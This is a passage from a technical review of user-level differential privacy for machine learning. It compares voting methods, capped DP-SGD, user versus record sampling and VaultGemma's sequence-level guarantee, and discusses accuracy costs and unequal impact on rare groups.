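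AE-DPFL adds noise to the vote counts, one per class, so a larger network doesn't require more noise. However, Zhu and colleagues concede that their method has the same dependence on d in the worst case. The noise term matches a known lower limit on the error of every user-level private method, so voting can't avoid it for all problems. They expect voting to do better when the data is easy enough for most users to agree, because the noise then rarely changes the label.

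A larger network can also lose more privacy if it needs more labels to learn the task. At σ = 25, going from 500 labels to 5,000 raises ε from 3.7 to about 14.5. In the user-level comparisons below, all methods started from an AlexNet already trained on a large public dataset, which makes it easier to learn from a few hundred labels.

Their most direct evidence on model size comes from record-level experiments with Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources. One source supplied the server's images, and the other three acted as users. They compared kNN-DPFL with a noisy-gradient method in which each user trains with record-level noise. They call this method DP-FedSGD, but it isn't the user-level variant that McMahan and colleagues tested. With webcam pictures on the server, switching from AlexNet to the larger ResNet-50 lowered the noisy-gradient method's accuracy from 32.6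 to 25.8 percent, at an ε of about 4. The same switch raised kNN-DPFL's accuracy from 75.4 percent at ε = 3.9 to 86.3 percent at ε = 2.8.

The direction of these results supports the argument, but the noise levels don't fit the method as described. Three users cast only three votes in total, so noise with a standard deviation of 15 or 25 would make the labels almost random. The reported accuracy is plausible only if Zhu and colleagues added the noise to the raw neighbour counts, which can be dozens per user. One user could then change a count by k instead of 1, and the user-level guarantee would be much weaker. These results are therefore weak evidence for user-level privacy with large models.

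### Voting against DP-FedAvg

The user-level experiments cover three tasks, all with δ = 10⁻³.

| Task | Users | Federated averaging without privacy | DP-FedAvg | AE-DPFL | ε (DP-FedAvg / AE-DPFL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 200 | 87.6% | 76.3% | 83.8% | 3.7 / 3.6 |
| CelebA | 300 | 84.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 4.0 / 4.0 |
| MNIST | 100 | 97.8% | 84.2% | 95.1% | 4.3 / 4.3 |

In the digits task, 140 users had house numbers from SVHN and 60 had handwritten digits from MNIST, while the server had images from USPS, another collection of digits. CelebA contains pictures of faces labelled with 40 attributes, and the users and the server had the same kind of data. In the MNIST task, each user had 600 images covering only six of the ten digits.

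AE-DPFL was more accurate on all three tasks. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* argues for testing whether such improvements are statistically significant. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because even the 1.8 percentage point difference on CelebA is large compared with the standard deviation over five runs, which was at most 0.3 points. It is less clear whether the conditions were fair to DP-FedAvg.

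The experiments had few users, which is the hardest case for averaging. DP-FedAvg selected each user with probability 0.05 in the digits task and 0.04 for CelebA, so an average round had 10 or 12 users. McMahan and colleagues had found that their method needs more than a thousand users per round. In a separate test on MNIST at ε = 5, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of users from 50 to 800 and found that DP-FedAvg gradually caught up with voting as the number grew. They don't report a test with thousands of users, so their results don't show which method would be better for a keyboard app with millions.

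The δ of 10⁻³ also gives a weak guarantee for groups of this size. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues consider, the expected number of exposures among 200 users would be 0.2. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the ε for 500 labels would rise from 3.7 to about 4.7. The large δ weakens the guarantees of both methods and doesn't obviously favour either one.

AE-DPFL had a clearer advantage in its access to the unlabelled server images, which DP-FedAvg didn't use. This matters most in the digits task, where the test images came from the same collection as the server's. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct for it by adding domain adaptation, which uses the unlabelled images to adjust a model to a new kind of data. Voting improved to 92.5 percent at ε = 2.8, but DP-FedAvg fell to 71.2 percent. The comparison is inconclusive because domain adaptation also made *non-private* averaging slightly worse, and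 Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit averaging. On MNIST, users and server had images from the same collection and voting still scored 10.9 points higher, so a mismatch between collections can't explain the whole advantage.

It isn't entirely clear how much noise Zhu and colleagues used in their DP-FedAvg baseline. They list a clipping limit of 0.08 and a noise parameter of 0.06. If 0.06 is the noise multiplier, as in their description of the algorithm, ε would exceed 100 after a single round. If it is the absolute noise on the sum of the updates, the multiplier is 0.75 and the reported values of ε are possible. They also searched over many settings for both methods, and ε doesn't include the privacy loss from that search.

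Voting, unlike averaging, requires each user to be able to train a useful model alone. Both methods failed in the tests when users had only around 50 images each. PATE's developer can avoid this by combining many users with little data into one teacher, but AE-DPFL keeps users separate. Users may also lack examples of some classes. In the MNIST task, only about 60 of the 100 users had examples of any given digit, which reduced the winning margins, and data-dependent accounting did not improve ε.

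The comparison therefore supports using voting when there are a few hundred users with plenty of data each and the task is classification with suitable unlabelled examples. It provides little evidence about settings with many users who each have little data.

### Voting among organisations

Later work has mostly applied voting to small groups of organisations that can train their own models. In FedKT, a method by Li and colleagues, each organisation trains several models and sends them to a server once. An organisation's votes count only if all its models agree. With 50 organisations and the Adult census data, accuracy was 76.8 percent at ε = 2.56 and 80.2 percent at ε = 4.73, compared with 82.2 percent without noise. In this version, the server receives unprotected models, so the organisations must trust it. The values of ε also depend on the data.

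*CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to reveal the example or the models to anyone else. For example, a hospital encrypts a difficult case and sends it to other hospitals, whose models classify it without decrypting it. A separate party called the privacy guardian adds noise to the votes, and only the hospital that asked learns the winning label. The hospitals can use different types of models, which averaging doesn't allow. The privacy guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of hospitals that collude.

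Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that voting suits small groups, and there is good evidence that averaging works poorly with a few dozen participants. But their reason, that federated learning needs "billions of participants" for differential privacy, is a large exaggeration, since Andrew and colleagues' estimates for six standard tasks assumed only a million users.

*Little is Enough* (2023) proposes *FedCT*, in which users vote repeatedly. They label the public examples, add the agreed labels to their own training data, retrain, and vote again. In the paper's tests, FedCT and PATE each had similar accuracy with and without differential privacy.

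### Voting on training settings

*DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) uses votes to choose training settings rather than labels. The usual method of private tuning does a random number of runs and releases only the best one. It assumes that nobody sees the other runs, but a federated server normally does.

In DP-HYPE, each user tries every candidate setting on their own data and votes for the k best. The users share out the noise as in AE-DPFL, and a secure sum gives the server the noisy total for every setting. Liebenow and colleagues use the replacement rule, under which one user can remove k votes and add k others. The sensitivity is √(2k), so the privacy loss depends on k but not on the number of candidates. With k = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, the noise on each total has a standard deviation of about 12.5 votes. (The paper calls this figure a variance, but its own formula gives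 ε = 1 only if it is a standard deviation.)

Limiting each user to a few votes is essential here. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity of Differentially Private Selection via Federated APIs*, studied the harder problem in which every user may score all d options. They proved that any method that accesses the data only through sums with Gaussian noise needs on the order of √d/ε users, whereas a trusted central server needs only about ln(d)/ε. For a million options, √d is 1,000 and ln(d) is about 14. Ordinary votes avoid this problem because a ballot with a single 1 has Euclidean length 1 however many options there are.

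Asi and colleagues propose a secure operation that reveals only whether a noisy total exceeds a noisy threshold. Results of "no" don't add to the privacy loss, and a developer who tests one option at a time can find a good one almost as accurately as a trusted server could. The operation is also simpler to secure than a search for the largest of many totals.

Liebenow and colleagues tested DP-HYPE with 50 to 250 users and 100 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate decay and momentum. When users had similar data, the chosen settings gave accuracy close to the best available, even at small ε. Accuracy fell when users' data differed strongly, because a setting that works well for the group may not be among any single user's top choices. Dropouts are also a problem because their share of the noise is lost. To tolerate the loss of a fifth of the users, each user must add noise with variance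 σ²/(0.8N) instead of σ²/N.

DP-HYPE would be useful for DP-FedAvg, whose published ε usually leaves out the privacy loss from tuning. Liebenow and colleagues didn't test that combination, because they trained the final models without differential privacy. A user working alone also can't judge the settings that matter most for DP-FedAvg, such as the clipping limit and the cohort size, because the effect of these settings depends on the other users' updates and on the noise in the average.

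## The case for protecting records and capping each user's share

DP-FedAvg and the voting methods both reorganise training around users. Protecting individual records and capping how many each user contributes avoids this, which suits a company that trains a language model in a data centre, where existing software mixes records from many people into large batches. McMahan and colleagues dismissed converting a record-level guarantee into a user-level one as prohibitive, but with better accounting, the conversion now weakens the guarantee far less.

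### How DP-SGD protects a record

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of each batch. DP-SGD handles each record's gradient separately. Each step has four parts.

1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability p.
2. Compute the gradient for each record, and shorten any gradient longer than the limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
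4. Update the model with the result.

With C = 1, each record can change the sum by at most 1, and the noise is calibrated to hide a change of that size. But a user with five records in the batch can change the sum by up to 5. Capping the number of records per user limits how much one user can change the sum. With a cap of one, the record-level and user-level guarantees are the same.

Developers can get most of the components they need from the JAX-Privacy library, which covers clipping, noise, batch selection and accounting, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. Chua and colleagues note that a cap requires minimal changes to existing record-level training, whereas sampling whole users may require changes to the data-loading software. The difference in running time was small in their tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language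 model. Record-level private training took 4 to 6 percent longer per step than non-private training, and a method that samples users took 6 to 9 percent longer.

### A tighter conversion

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly what DP-SGD guarantees to a user with at most K records. They later published the work as *Learning with User-Level Differential Privacy Under Fixed Compute Budgets*.

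The generic conversion ignores the fact that in DP-SGD, a user's records rarely end up in the same batch. If K = 10 and p = 0.01, a batch contains none of the user's records 90.4 percent of the time, one record 9.1 percent of the time, and two or more only 0.4 percent of the time. The number of records in a batch follows a binomial distribution, and in the worst case each record moves the sum by the full limit C in the same direction. The accountant therefore compares two distributions for each step, measured in units of C:

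N(0, z²) without the user, and N(c, z²) with the user, where c is drawn from Binomial(K, p).

A numerical accountant can then combine the privacy losses of all the steps. Charles and colleagues prove that the result is tight, meaning that some loss function and pair of datasets reach it exactly.

They compared the two conversions for caps of up to 10 records, using 2,000 steps, p = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The ε from their conversion grew almost in proportion to the cap, while the generic ε grew exponentially. At noise multipliers of 0.5 and 1, the generic calculation gave no finite ε once the cap was large enough. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, say that earlier work had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

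### Sampling records or sampling users

A developer training in a data centre can also sample whole users. In each step, the developer selects users at random, averages the gradients of up to G records from each, clips each user's average and adds noise. This is essentially DP-FedSGD, which McMahan and colleagues tested alongside DP-FedAvg. Unlike a phone network, a data centre has all the records in one place, so the developer can choose either kind of sampling.

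Charles and colleagues compare the noise at equal computing cost. Suppose that each step can process B gradients. With record sampling, the noise on the average gradient has standard deviation z_r · C_r / B. With user sampling, only B/G users fit into a step, so the noise is z_u · C_u · G / B. Record sampling therefore has less noise when

z_r · C_r < G · z_u · C_u.

Which method needs less noise depends largely on how similar a user's records are. If all of a user's gradients point in the same direction, their average is as long as each of them, so record sampling and user sampling need the same clipping limit. Record sampling then appears to need no more noise than user sampling. Suppose a user has 32 records and each method samples with probability 1/64. Record sampling picks at most one of the records in about 91 percent of steps, which spreads the user's influence over many steps. User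 sampling takes all 32 records at once, on average in one step out of 64, and privacy loss grows more than proportionally with the user's influence in a single step. Charles and colleagues have only a partial proof that record sampling never needs more noise in this case, but their numerical results support it.

If the gradients are instead perpendicular to each other, the average of G gradients is shorter by a factor of √G. With 16 records per user, the developer can reduce both the clipping limit and the noise to a quarter. Record sampling can't benefit from this because it clips every gradient before averaging. In calculations for this case with 1,024 users and 32 records each, user sampling often had less noise than record sampling, especially when ε was small or the batches were large.

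Charles and colleagues got similar results in a simulation, where they estimated the average of 32-dimensional data from 256 users with 16 records each. User sampling with one record per user was about as accurate as record sampling, or more accurate, in every setting they tried. Using more records per user helped when each user's records varied a lot, when ε was small, or when the developer could use larger batches.

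### Choosing the cap

For record sampling, a low cap discards data from active users, while a high cap adds noise for everyone in order to protect the few users with the most records. Charles and colleagues recommend setting the cap at the median number of records per user. They tested the rule on two datasets:

| | Stack Overflow | CC-News |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Questions and answers about programming | News articles |
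| User | A person with an account | A web domain |
| Users in the training data | 342,477 | About 7,400 |
| Records in the training data | 135.8 million | 661,600 |
| Median records per user | 183 | 16 |
| Most records from one user | 194,200 | 24,400 |
| Cap that worked well | 128 | 16 |

The caps that worked well varied little with ε or the amount of computation, but they leave out most of the data. Even if every user had reached the cap, training would have used at most 32 percent of the Stack Overflow records and 18 percent of the CC-News records. The median also depends on private data, so a developer should estimate it with a differentially private method.

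Chua and colleagues' results don't support the median rule. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, where the median sender has two records, and measured perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). At ε = 1, perplexity was 35.67 with a cap of two, 34.26 with a cap of five and 35.23 with a cap of ten. The cap of two was also the worst of the three at ε = 3 and ε = 8. On BookSum, a collection of book summaries in which each book counted as a user, the median was 28.5 records, but a cap of ten or lower was best at every ε. Their procedure repeats records for users who have fewer than the cap, which may have affected these results. Charles and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not work in every setting. A developer could start with the median and try other caps on public data.

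User sampling has a similar setting, G, the number of records taken from each selected user. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger G means fewer users per step. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, increasing the cohort to 512 users before taking more than one record from each worked best. Earlier federated experiments on this dataset had used 1,000 users with 256 records each. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss with 4,096 users and 64 records each, which takes about the same computation.

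They choose G and the cohort size by repeatedly doubling whichever one reduces the estimated noise more. To estimate the effect of G, they compute gradients for 128 sampled users and measure how much averaging shortens them. Their printed formula omits the division by cohort size, presumably by mistake, and would always favour increasing G. On both datasets, the settings chosen this way were close to the best ones.

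### Choosing which records to keep

A cap also forces the developer to decide which of a user's records to keep. Chua and colleagues compared keeping random records, the longest, the shortest, and those the original model predicted worst or best. None of these choices weakens the guarantee, because each depends only on the user's own records and a model that wasn't trained on the private data.

Keeping the longest records was best at every ε for record-level training on the Enron emails with a cap of ten. At ε = 8, perplexity was 28.23 with the longest records, 28.51 with random ones and 28.70 with the shortest. The choice of records made almost no difference on BookSum, where even the shortest records were fairly long.

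Because user sampling doesn't need a fixed selection of each user's text, Chua and colleagues could join all of a user's text into one document and take new random stretches from it whenever they selected the user. Over a whole training run, the model can therefore train on much more of an active user's text than it could with a fixed cap. This method gave the best results on both datasets. On the Enron emails at ε = 1, perplexity was 34.01 with random stretches and 35.68 with the shortest records.

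### Which method performed better

Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on two datasets, after removing text that overlapped with them from the model's original training data. They compared the methods with 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 gradients per step. On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as record sampling in every setting. Its advantage was largest at small ε and with the most computation.

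The results for CC-News are less clear. The paper reports that user sampling did better in many settings, especially with a small ε or a lot of computation. But Ganesh and Charles later wrote that record sampling was better on CC-News when they wanted more privacy or used little computation. The two accounts conflict on strict privacy, but in both, user sampling benefits more from extra computation. Extra computation helps record sampling only by allowing a larger batch, which reduces the relative noise by less and less as the batch grows. With user sampling, the developer can also take more records per user, which shortens the averaged gradients and allows a lower clipping limit.

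Both methods improved on the original model in all settings. For CC-News, though, Charles and colleagues assumed ten times as many users as the dataset has in their privacy accounting. When they varied this number, record sampling gained more from additional users. They also shuffled the data instead of sampling it at random, so the values of ε are useful for comparing the methods but are not real guarantees.

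Chua and colleagues found a much smaller difference. After tuning both methods, they measured these perplexities:

| ε | Enron, record sampling | Enron, user sampling | BookSum, record sampling | BookSum, user sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

User sampling was better in seven of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.2. On the Enron emails, choosing the right records or the right cap mattered more than choosing the method. Record sampling was more sensitive to the clipping limit, probably because single gradients vary more in length than averages do. Developers may therefore have to spend more effort tuning that limit.

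Record sampling with a cap is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who already has record-level software, many users and a limited computing budget. But developers who can load data by user will usually get a somewhat better model from user sampling. Ganesh and Charles observe that the training strategy they recommend for data centres looks more like federated learning.

### Records that belong to several people

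A cap is simple to apply when each record has one owner. But an email has a sender and one or more recipients, and may contain private information about all of them. Chua and colleagues counted only the sender as the user, so their cap doesn't limit the number of emails to any one recipient.

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, define user-level privacy for records with several owners and propose a greedy algorithm for choosing which records to keep. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) models the same task as a hypergraph in which each user is a point and each record connects its owners. The aim is to keep as many records as possible, with at most b per user. The paper's algorithm splits this work across many machines. Shared ownership also complicates the privacy definition, because keeping one person's email can count toward another person's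 cap, and removing a user may change which of the other users' records remain.

### Why VaultGemma protects sequences

To cap or sample users, a developer has to know who wrote each record, which is often impossible for the text used to train a general language model from scratch. Developers can instead protect each sequence of tokens, as Google did with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model with DP-SGD on web pages, code and scientific articles from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

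The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so one sequence can contain part of a document or text by several people. They also sampled documents from some sources up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For a short post that appears in seven sequences, the generic conversion gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

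The protection weakens further for someone who has written a lot. If a person's text fills 13 sequences (roughly 10,000 words), the generic conversion gives an ε of 26 and a δ above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Charles and colleagues' accountant would give a much better result, because each batch contained only about one sequence in 25,000, and two of the person's sequences would rarely appear in the same batch. Google hasn't published such a figure, and without author labels nobody knows how many sequences a given person's text fills.

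VaultGemma's δ is high even for single sequences. The 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above one divided by the number of sequences, when it should be far below that. This is less serious than it sounds because the noise is Gaussian.

In *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call sequences a natural unit for this mixture of data, but add that where data clearly maps to users, "user-level differential privacy would be a better choice". They explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that was not trained on it, but if many sequences contain information about the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it. A phone number mentioned once therefore has strong protection, but a number in the signature of hundreds of forum posts may not.

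The technical report tested the model by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated the test with text that appears at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6 percent of 14,460 passages, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model about twice its size.

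The guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so this result doesn't contradict it. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check VaultGemma's training data, and text repeated across the web often comes from many sources, so the result doesn't show how often the model would reproduce one person's private writing. But it shows that testing randomly chosen samples can miss repeated text, where a sequence-level guarantee is weakest.

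The choice of unit was not due to a lack of suitable methods. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the research used to plan VaultGemma's training, notes that its experiments fit user-level privacy better than record-level privacy. The experiments estimated the effect of very large batches without accounting for repeated use of the same text, as if a fixed number of users each had an endless supply of new text. A developer with reliable author labels could probably plan a user-level run the same way, though it would need more noise because there would be fewer users than sequences.

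### The unit of privacy in recent work

Many researchers also use record-level privacy when the data has user labels, partly because it is simpler to explain. The monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that record-level privacy may not adequately protect people whose emails, documents or messages are used for training, because one person's records are related to each other. It still uses record-level privacy by default for clarity, and notes that most of its methods work whether the unit being protected is a record or a user.

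Language-model papers from 2026 use a wide range of units:

- Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and protected sequences of 512 tokens.
- Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, trained a model to solve problems by trial and error and protected each problem together with its reference answer.
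- *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects single characters in what people type to a model, and doesn't concern training.
- *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private data to decide how to combine public datasets. It protects single records by default and adds a user-level version for the Enron emails.

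Only one of these four papers protects whole users, and only as a variant. Four papers are too few to estimate how common user-level privacy is. Including federated learning papers would raise the proportion, since methods like that of Mehmood and colleagues clip each user's whole update. But outside federated learning, a "differentially private" language model may not protect a person's whole contribution.

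Some units smaller than a user make sense for their purpose. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a company may want to keep its test questions confidential, whoever wrote them. The model generates several answers to each question, and Zhao and colleagues clip the combined gradient of those answers once, just as user sampling clips the combined gradient of a user's records. They note that someone who contributed several questions gets a weaker guarantee.

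*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* has user labels for its emails. Its user-level version samples users instead of converting a record-level guarantee, averages the gradients of up to a fixed number of emails from each user, and clips the average.

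## How much accuracy whole-user protection costs

McMahan and colleagues argued that a developer with enough users can protect their privacy by using more computation, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested the same method with 100 to 300 users and measured accuracy losses of 1.7 to 13.6 points. The two results are compatible because McMahan and colleagues had 763,430 users. The results don't establish how many users are enough, or whether that number rises as models get larger.

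### The Reddit experiment

McMahan and colleagues grouped public Reddit posts by author. They dropped users with fewer than 1,600 tokens and kept exactly 1,600 from each of the others, which left 763,430 users and about 1.2 billion tokens. The model was an LSTM with 1.35 million parameters, small enough for a phone, and it predicted the next word from a dictionary of 10,000. Accuracy is the share of the 75,122 test tokens for which the model's first choice was right. A word outside the dictionary always counts as a mistake, which keeps every score low.

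The table shows their results after 5,000 rounds, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and a noise multiplier of 1 in the private rows. The fifth column gives values for a hypothetical population of 100 million users, assuming the same accuracy.

| Noise σ | Clipping limit S | Users per round | ε | ε with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 17.62% |
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 4.63 | 1.15 | 17.49% |
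| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 2.31 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

With 5,000 users per round, the private model's accuracy was 0.13 percentage points lower than the non-private model's, a difference of about 98 words in the whole test set. The sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 0.14 points. The error in the difference is somewhat smaller because both models were tested on the same words, but the loss is small either way.

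The models in the last two rows lost 0.58 and 1.29 points of accuracy. Their ε is lower because each user takes part less often, and their accuracy is lower because the noise is two and four times as high. A developer who can't train on 5,000 users per round therefore loses accuracy.

Whether a loss of 1.29 points is large depends on the alternative. Without a privacy guarantee, a keyboard developer might have to train on public text instead of on what people type. McMahan and colleagues compared a model trained on public social media posts with one trained on a private dataset closer to real keyboard use, and tested both on the keyboard-like text. The model trained on public posts scored 2.50 points lower. The 1.29-point loss, the largest among the differentially private models, is about half that, although the two losses come from different datasets.

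The same clipping limits and noise levels also worked with larger dictionaries of 20,000 or 30,000 words, even though these give the model many more parameters. The larger dictionaries improved accuracy only modestly.

### Sixty times the computation

To reach 17.5 percent accuracy, the private run needs 24.9 million user updates (4,980 rounds with 5,000 users each). The non-private run needs 412,000 (4,120 rounds with 100 users each). The private run therefore needs 60.4 times as many updates, because it uses 50 times as many users per round and about 1.2 times as many rounds. It would process about 40 billion tokens, compared with about 0.7 billion for the non-private run.

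McMahan and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the run with 5,000 users per round, instead of carrying it out, by training with 100 users per round and the same noise of 0.003. To check this method, they compared actual runs with 100 and 1,250 users per round at a noise of 0.012, and the accuracy curves were almost identical. The 1,250-user run was the only one with a meaningful guarantee of its own, and it used the settings of the table's worst row. The check therefore went up to only a quarter of the main result's users per round, at four times the noise.

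Later tests on Google's keyboard supported the assumption, but a test on another kind of model gave contrary evidence. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* uses the same shortcut and tests it by holding the noise on the average gradient fixed while varying the number of examples per batch. At a medium noise level, a small model's final loss (lower is better) was 3.59 with batches of 128, 3.97 with 512, 4.01 with 2,048 and 4.06 with 8,192. The researchers had expected larger batches to do at least as well, and found no explanation. Most of the difference lies between 128 and 512, so an estimate from a very small batch could be too optimistic, while one from a batch of a thousand or more is probably close. The test doesn't carry over directly, because a cohort of 100 Reddit users contains far more text than a batch of 128 sequences.

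The comparison may also be unfair to the non-private baseline, which used one-sixtieth of the computation. With the full amount, a developer could have trained a larger model. McMahan and colleagues found that larger cohorts gave diminishing returns without noise, so the baseline would have gained little from more users per round. They didn't test how much a larger model would have helped.

### Common words and rare words

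A model can keep its average accuracy and still get worse at unusual language. McMahan and colleagues suspected that noise would push the model towards common words, because a rare word's parameters receive few updates but as much noise as any others. To test this, they took the model's ten most likely words at each position in a sample of the test set and counted how many were among the 10, 50 or 100 most frequent words in the dictionary.

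More accurate models relied less on frequent words. Noise had little effect on this bias until it was high enough to lower accuracy. Even then, the degraded model was about as biased as a model of similar quality with less noise. By this measure, the main private model had no additional bias.

However, the measure is an average over everyone's text. If a loss of 0.13 points fell entirely on 5 percent of users, each of them would lose 2.6 points, and a reader could not tell this from the accuracy figure or the word count.

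### More users or more text from each

Theory gives a more general account of how the cost depends on the data. Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, studied training with n users who contribute m records each. For convex problems, a well-behaved class that excludes neural networks, the error has two parts:

- ordinary sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/√(mn);
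- the additional error due to privacy, which falls in proportion to 1/(n√m·ε).

The sampling error depends only on the total number of records. The privacy cost depends on who supplied them. Suppose that a developer starts with 100,000 users and 100 records from each, and can afford ten times as much data:

| | Users | Records per user | Total records | Sampling error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
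| Start | 100,000 | 100 | 10 million | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 million | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Ten times the text | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 million | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Adding data by recruiting more users reduces the accuracy lost to privacy protection about three times as much as adding it by collecting more records from the original users. To match that reduction without recruiting anyone, the developer would need 10,000 records from each original user, or a billion in total.

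The factor of 1/n arises because one user's share of an average shrinks as more people join. The factor of 1/√m arises because, if everyone's records come from the same distribution, the average of a user's m gradients varies less from user to user as m grows. To take advantage of this, Levy and colleagues privately find a small region that contains nearly all the users' averages, then clip every average to that region and match the noise to its width. DP-FedAvg clips around zero, so its limit S has to leave room for the part of the update that all users share, and it benefits less when users' updates are similar.

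The benefit of more text per user depends on how alike users are. Levy and colleagues point out that if users' distributions can differ arbitrarily, more records per user don't reduce the accuracy lost to privacy at all. Real users fall between identical and arbitrarily different, and the paper's advice to collect data from more users holds in either case.

More text also can't fully replace users, because with a fixed number of users n, some error remains even if each supplies unlimited records. This minimum error shrinks exponentially with εn, so it matters only for tiny groups. The method for averaging vectors with d coordinates has a stricter requirement, on the order of √(d·ln(1/δ))/ε users. For the Reddit model at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this is about 5,300 users, before constants and logarithmic factors.

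*User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) extends the 1/√m saving to a much wider range of learning problems and to users with little data. The number of users required when each has m records is roughly the number required when each has one, multiplied by ln(1/δ)^1.5/(ε√m), plus a small fixed term. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ the multiplier is about 94/√m, so if we ignore the constants, the bound gives a saving only when users have about 9,000 records or more. The bound shows how the requirement falls as records per user increase, but a developer with 100 records per user can't rely on it.

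### Who loses the accuracy

Bagdasaryan et al. (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that the accuracy loss falls most heavily on groups that are rare in the data or harder to learn. Most of their experiments used record-level privacy. In the clearest one, they removed over 90 percent of the images of the digit 8 from MNIST, leaving 500. Trained without privacy, the model recognised 97 percent of eights and 99 percent of twos. Trained at ε = 6.23, it recognised 98 percent of twos but only 77 percent of eights.

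The gap came from clipping and noise together. With either one alone, accuracy on eights was 93 percent. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three eights, and because the model is bad at them, their gradients are long. Clipping shortens these gradients the most, and the noise then hides much of what is left, so the model stays bad at eights and their gradients stay long. Training for longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap.

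They found the same pattern in classifying the gender of 500 darker-skinned and 29,500 lighter-skinned faces, and in judging the sentiment of 1,000 tweets in African-American English and 60,000 in standard English.

"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" reports one user-level experiment, which trained a next-word model with 10 million parameters on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private and non-private models had similar overall accuracy, about 18 percent, but the private model used a smaller range of words. Compared with the non-private model, it was less accurate for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about equal for people with large vocabularies, and much better for people with tiny ones. The last result is mostly an artefact, since those people posted mainly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single "unknown" token.

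Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the pattern to the length of the updates. Simple posts produce short, similar updates that clipping leaves intact, while complex posts produce long ones that it shortens. This fits the bias from clipping described earlier, but it doesn't explain why people with the largest vocabularies lost no accuracy. The experiment also provided almost no privacy. With 100 users per round, a clipping limit of 10 and noise of 0.001, the noise multiplier was 0.01, which puts ε in the thousands. The result still shows how clipping and that amount of noise affect a model, but a developer would need about 10,000 users per round to add so little noise at a multiplier of 1.

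Later researchers have disagreed about whether the unequal loss is inevitable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies that confirmed that the loss is unequal, including one that found this even for well-represented groups whose data was more complex. According to a 2023 study, however, most of this work reused settings tuned for non-private training, and private models with their own tuned settings need not be less fair.

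Demelius and colleagues tested that claim on six datasets with record-level privacy at ε = 5. With reused settings, privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six. Tuning the private model improved overall accuracy on all six, but it narrowed the gap on only two of those four and eliminated it on one. Settings that gave higher accuracy usually gave smaller gaps, so tuning is worthwhile, although it adds to the privacy loss. The results also depended on the measure of fairness. On census income data, for instance, privacy widened the gap in accuracy but not in how well the model ranked people.

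Starting from a model trained on public data may help more. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned such models with record-level privacy and came within a few percent of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets. On the two datasets of medical images, performance gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in non-private models. A model that already recognises the relevant features probably produces shorter gradients for rare groups, so clipping would remove less, though this explanation is untested here.

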